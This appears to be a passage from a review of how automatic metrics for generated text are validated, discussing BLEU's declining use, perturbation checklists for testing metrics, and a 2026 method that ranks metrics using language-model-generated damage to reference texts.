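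The share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 89% in 2020 to 62% in 2025, although translation was the task where BLEU had the best support. In 2025, 39% of translation papers used COMET, a metric trained on ratings of translations. BLEU is still the most common automatic metric in both translation and dialogue, even though the evidence against it is strongest in dialogue.

Researchers also usually do not say what a metric is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators read 50 of the papers. The annotators found a stated criterion for at most 36% of 183 metrics. The figure for BLEU was 12%. Without a stated criterion, it is unclear which human ratings the metric should agree with.

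When researchers did compare judges with people, their agreement depended on the criterion. In 70 papers that annotators read in full, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that judges struggle with specific qualities of language. Another possible explanation is that current systems nearly always write fluently, and a narrow range of quality would lower the correlation even for a good judge.

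### Damaging one property at a time

A researcher with few human ratings can still test whether a metric responds to particular errors. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues damaged one property of each human-written text and measured how far the metric scores fell. They tested 25 metrics on six tasks, including captioning and dialogue but not surface realisation.

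Sai and colleagues treated properties separately because human ratings of different properties often disagree. On 2,007 rated captions, correctness and thoroughness had a Kendall correlation of only 0.41. In dialogue, ratings of how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was correlated at 0.76, but ratings of whether it repeated itself, asked enough questions or made sense had low correlations with most of the others. They conclude that a single score is inadequate for such tasks. In translation, by contrast, an earlier study found a Pearson correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy.

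A single score could in fact correlate well with two loosely related criteria. If their Pearson correlation is 0.41, the sum of the two standardised ratings correlates with each of them at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.41}{2}} \approx 0.84$$

If this score fell, a developer would not know whether the captions had become less correct or less thorough. A correlation with overall quality can hide the same ambiguity.

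Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates, which are rules for changing a text automatically. One changes the gender of the people in a caption, so that "Two girls are playing with a doll" becomes "Two boys are playing with a doll". Another replaces a chatbot's reply with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" Some templates, such as one that changes "2 hours" to "two hours", do not affect the quality of the text, so a good metric's score should stay the same.

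Fifteen computer science graduates gave each template a penalty from 0 to 10 for how much it altered a text. The researchers converted these penalties to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted them from 1. If p is the original text, $\hat{p}$ the changed text, h the human score and f the metric's score on the same scale, the metric's deviation is

$$s = \big(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big)$$

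Suppose the average penalty is 7, so the human score falls from 1 to 0.3. If the metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, then s is −0.70 + 0.05, or −0.65. A negative value means the metric's score fell too little, and a positive value means it fell too much.

This method needs very few ratings because the annotators judged templates instead of individual texts. However, every text changed by a given template gets the same penalty, even though removing the frisbee from a caption about a dog catching it is worse than removing a tree in the background.

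#### Captions and dialogue

In captioning, the tests exposed a weakness in ViLBERTScore, one of the best metrics at the time, which uses a neural network trained on images and text. Its scores changed too little when the researchers altered people's gender, the order of objects or attributes such as colour in the captions. These errors are realistic because captioning systems tend to fall back on the most common genders, objects and attributes in their training data. SPICE did well on some of the changes that ViLBERTScore missed and badly on others, so the two might work better together.

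In dialogue, annotators heavily penalised replacing a real reply with a stock one such as "ok" or "thanks", but no metric's score fell enough to reflect this. ADEM had shown the same fault in 2019.

Metrics that correlated well with human ratings could still do badly on these tests. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that agreed best with raters on several tasks, including captioning. Yet on translations their scores fell far too little when "It will rain on Monday" became "It will not rain on Monday", or when a name or number changed. A metric can miss all errors of this kind and still correlate well with ratings if the rated texts contain few of them.

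Some of the failures may come from the way the study measured deviation. BERTScore's raw scores occupy a narrow range, so replacing a perfect text with an unrelated one might lower the score by only about 0.15, which looks like a large deviation from the human penalty. The metric could still score every damaged text below its original. This might explain why Sai and colleagues found BERTScore poor at detecting jumbled words, while González-Chávez and colleagues, who looked only at the order of the scores, found it the best of their metrics on shuffled captions. The narrow range can also make BERTScore look better than it is. It passed a test in which its score should not fall when another correct reference replaces the original, but this test is easy to pass for a metric whose scores vary little.

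It seems safest to use these tests to rule metrics out for particular purposes. If a metric gives captions with the right and wrong gender nearly the same score, and does not consistently score the right one higher, a developer worried about that error should not rely on it. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because each test makes one change to a good human sentence, whereas real systems make several errors at once and differ in style and in what they mention. A metric could penalise every wrong colour and still rank two captioning systems in the wrong order, because the better one describes correct details that the references leave out.

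### Ranking metrics by controlled damage

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, went further and used artificial damage to rank metrics without human ratings. A language model rewrote each reference text at one of six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5), but despite the paper's title, it did not judge the texts. The researchers then scored each rewritten text against the original with every metric. A good metric should give lower scores to more heavily damaged texts, so they calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric's scores and the negated damage levels.

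The method is useful only if it favours the same metrics as human ratings do. To test this, Eigler and colleagues used data sets that already had ratings. For each of k metrics, they calculated one correlation with human ratings of real outputs, $r_{\text{hum}}$, and one with the damage levels, $r_{\text{syn}}$. The meta-correlation is the Spearman correlation ρ between the two lists:

$$MC = \rho\big((r_{\text{hum}}^{1}, \ldots, r_{\text{hum}}^{k}),\ (r_{\text{syn}}^{1}, \ldots, r_{\text{syn}}^{k})\big)$$

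A meta-correlation of 1 means that both methods rank the metrics in the same order, even if none of the metrics is good. If three metrics correlate with human ratings at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and with the damage levels at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the meta-correlation is 1, but a developer who relied on the second set of figures would badly overestimate all three metrics. The method can help someone choose between metrics, but it cannot show that the best one is valid enough to use.

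The experiments tested seven metrics, each in several settings, on question answering, summarisation and translation. Three language models produced the damage, and the table gives meta-correlations for two of them when their prompts included examples of each level of damage.

| Task and data | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Czech | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Question answering, Ukrainian | 0.72 | 0.68 |
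| Question answering, English (MOCHA) | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Summarisation, English | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The method worked best on questions about regional knowledge in Czech and Slovak, where several meta-correlations exceeded 0.9. Rewording the prompt made little difference on the Czech questions, but changing the model could make a large difference, especially on summaries, where Llama 3.3 70B had a meta-correlation of only 0.04 in one setting.

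The figures for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation are high partly because the standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters. It therefore failed on Ukrainian text and scored badly under both methods, which made the rankings easier to match. Eigler and colleagues attribute the low English-to-Czech figures to the high quality of the systems, which leaves little difference for a metric to detect. They expected higher figures for Icelandic, where the outputs vary more, but these were hardly better.

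Using several settings of each metric may also have raised the meta-correlation. BLEU's correlations with both human ratings and damage levels fell as its word sequences got longer. Ranking versions of BLEU correctly counts towards the meta-correlation, but it does not help a developer choose between BLEU and BERTScore.

Researchers need human ratings to calculate a meta-correlation. On a task with no ratings, they can rank metrics by damage but cannot tell whether to trust the ranking. Meta-correlations from other tasks vary too much to be a good guide. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task may still require a small set of human ratings, as well as its own definition of damage.

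Those ratings should cover outputs from real systems. Like perturbation testing, the Meta-Judge method starts from human references, so it cannot reveal a bias against a particular kind of system. In the 2020 Surface Realisation Shared Task, BLEU underrated Concordia's fluent sentences because they differed from the originals, and damaging the originals would not have exposed this. Meta-Judge also correlates scores for single texts, which provides little evidence of how well a metric compares whole systems.

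Eigler and colleagues did not test captioning, surface realisation or dialogue, and their method would need changes for each. In surface realisation, many errors affect grammar or word order, while the damage levels describe changes in meaning. In captioning, a good caption may mention something that the damaged reference never contained. Dialogue is the hardest case because every test text is derived from the recorded reply. If that reply is "Welcome home!", the test will include paraphrases and corruptions of it, but never "Was it warm there?" A word-overlap metric could therefore track the damage closely and still give a good reply such as this a score of zero.
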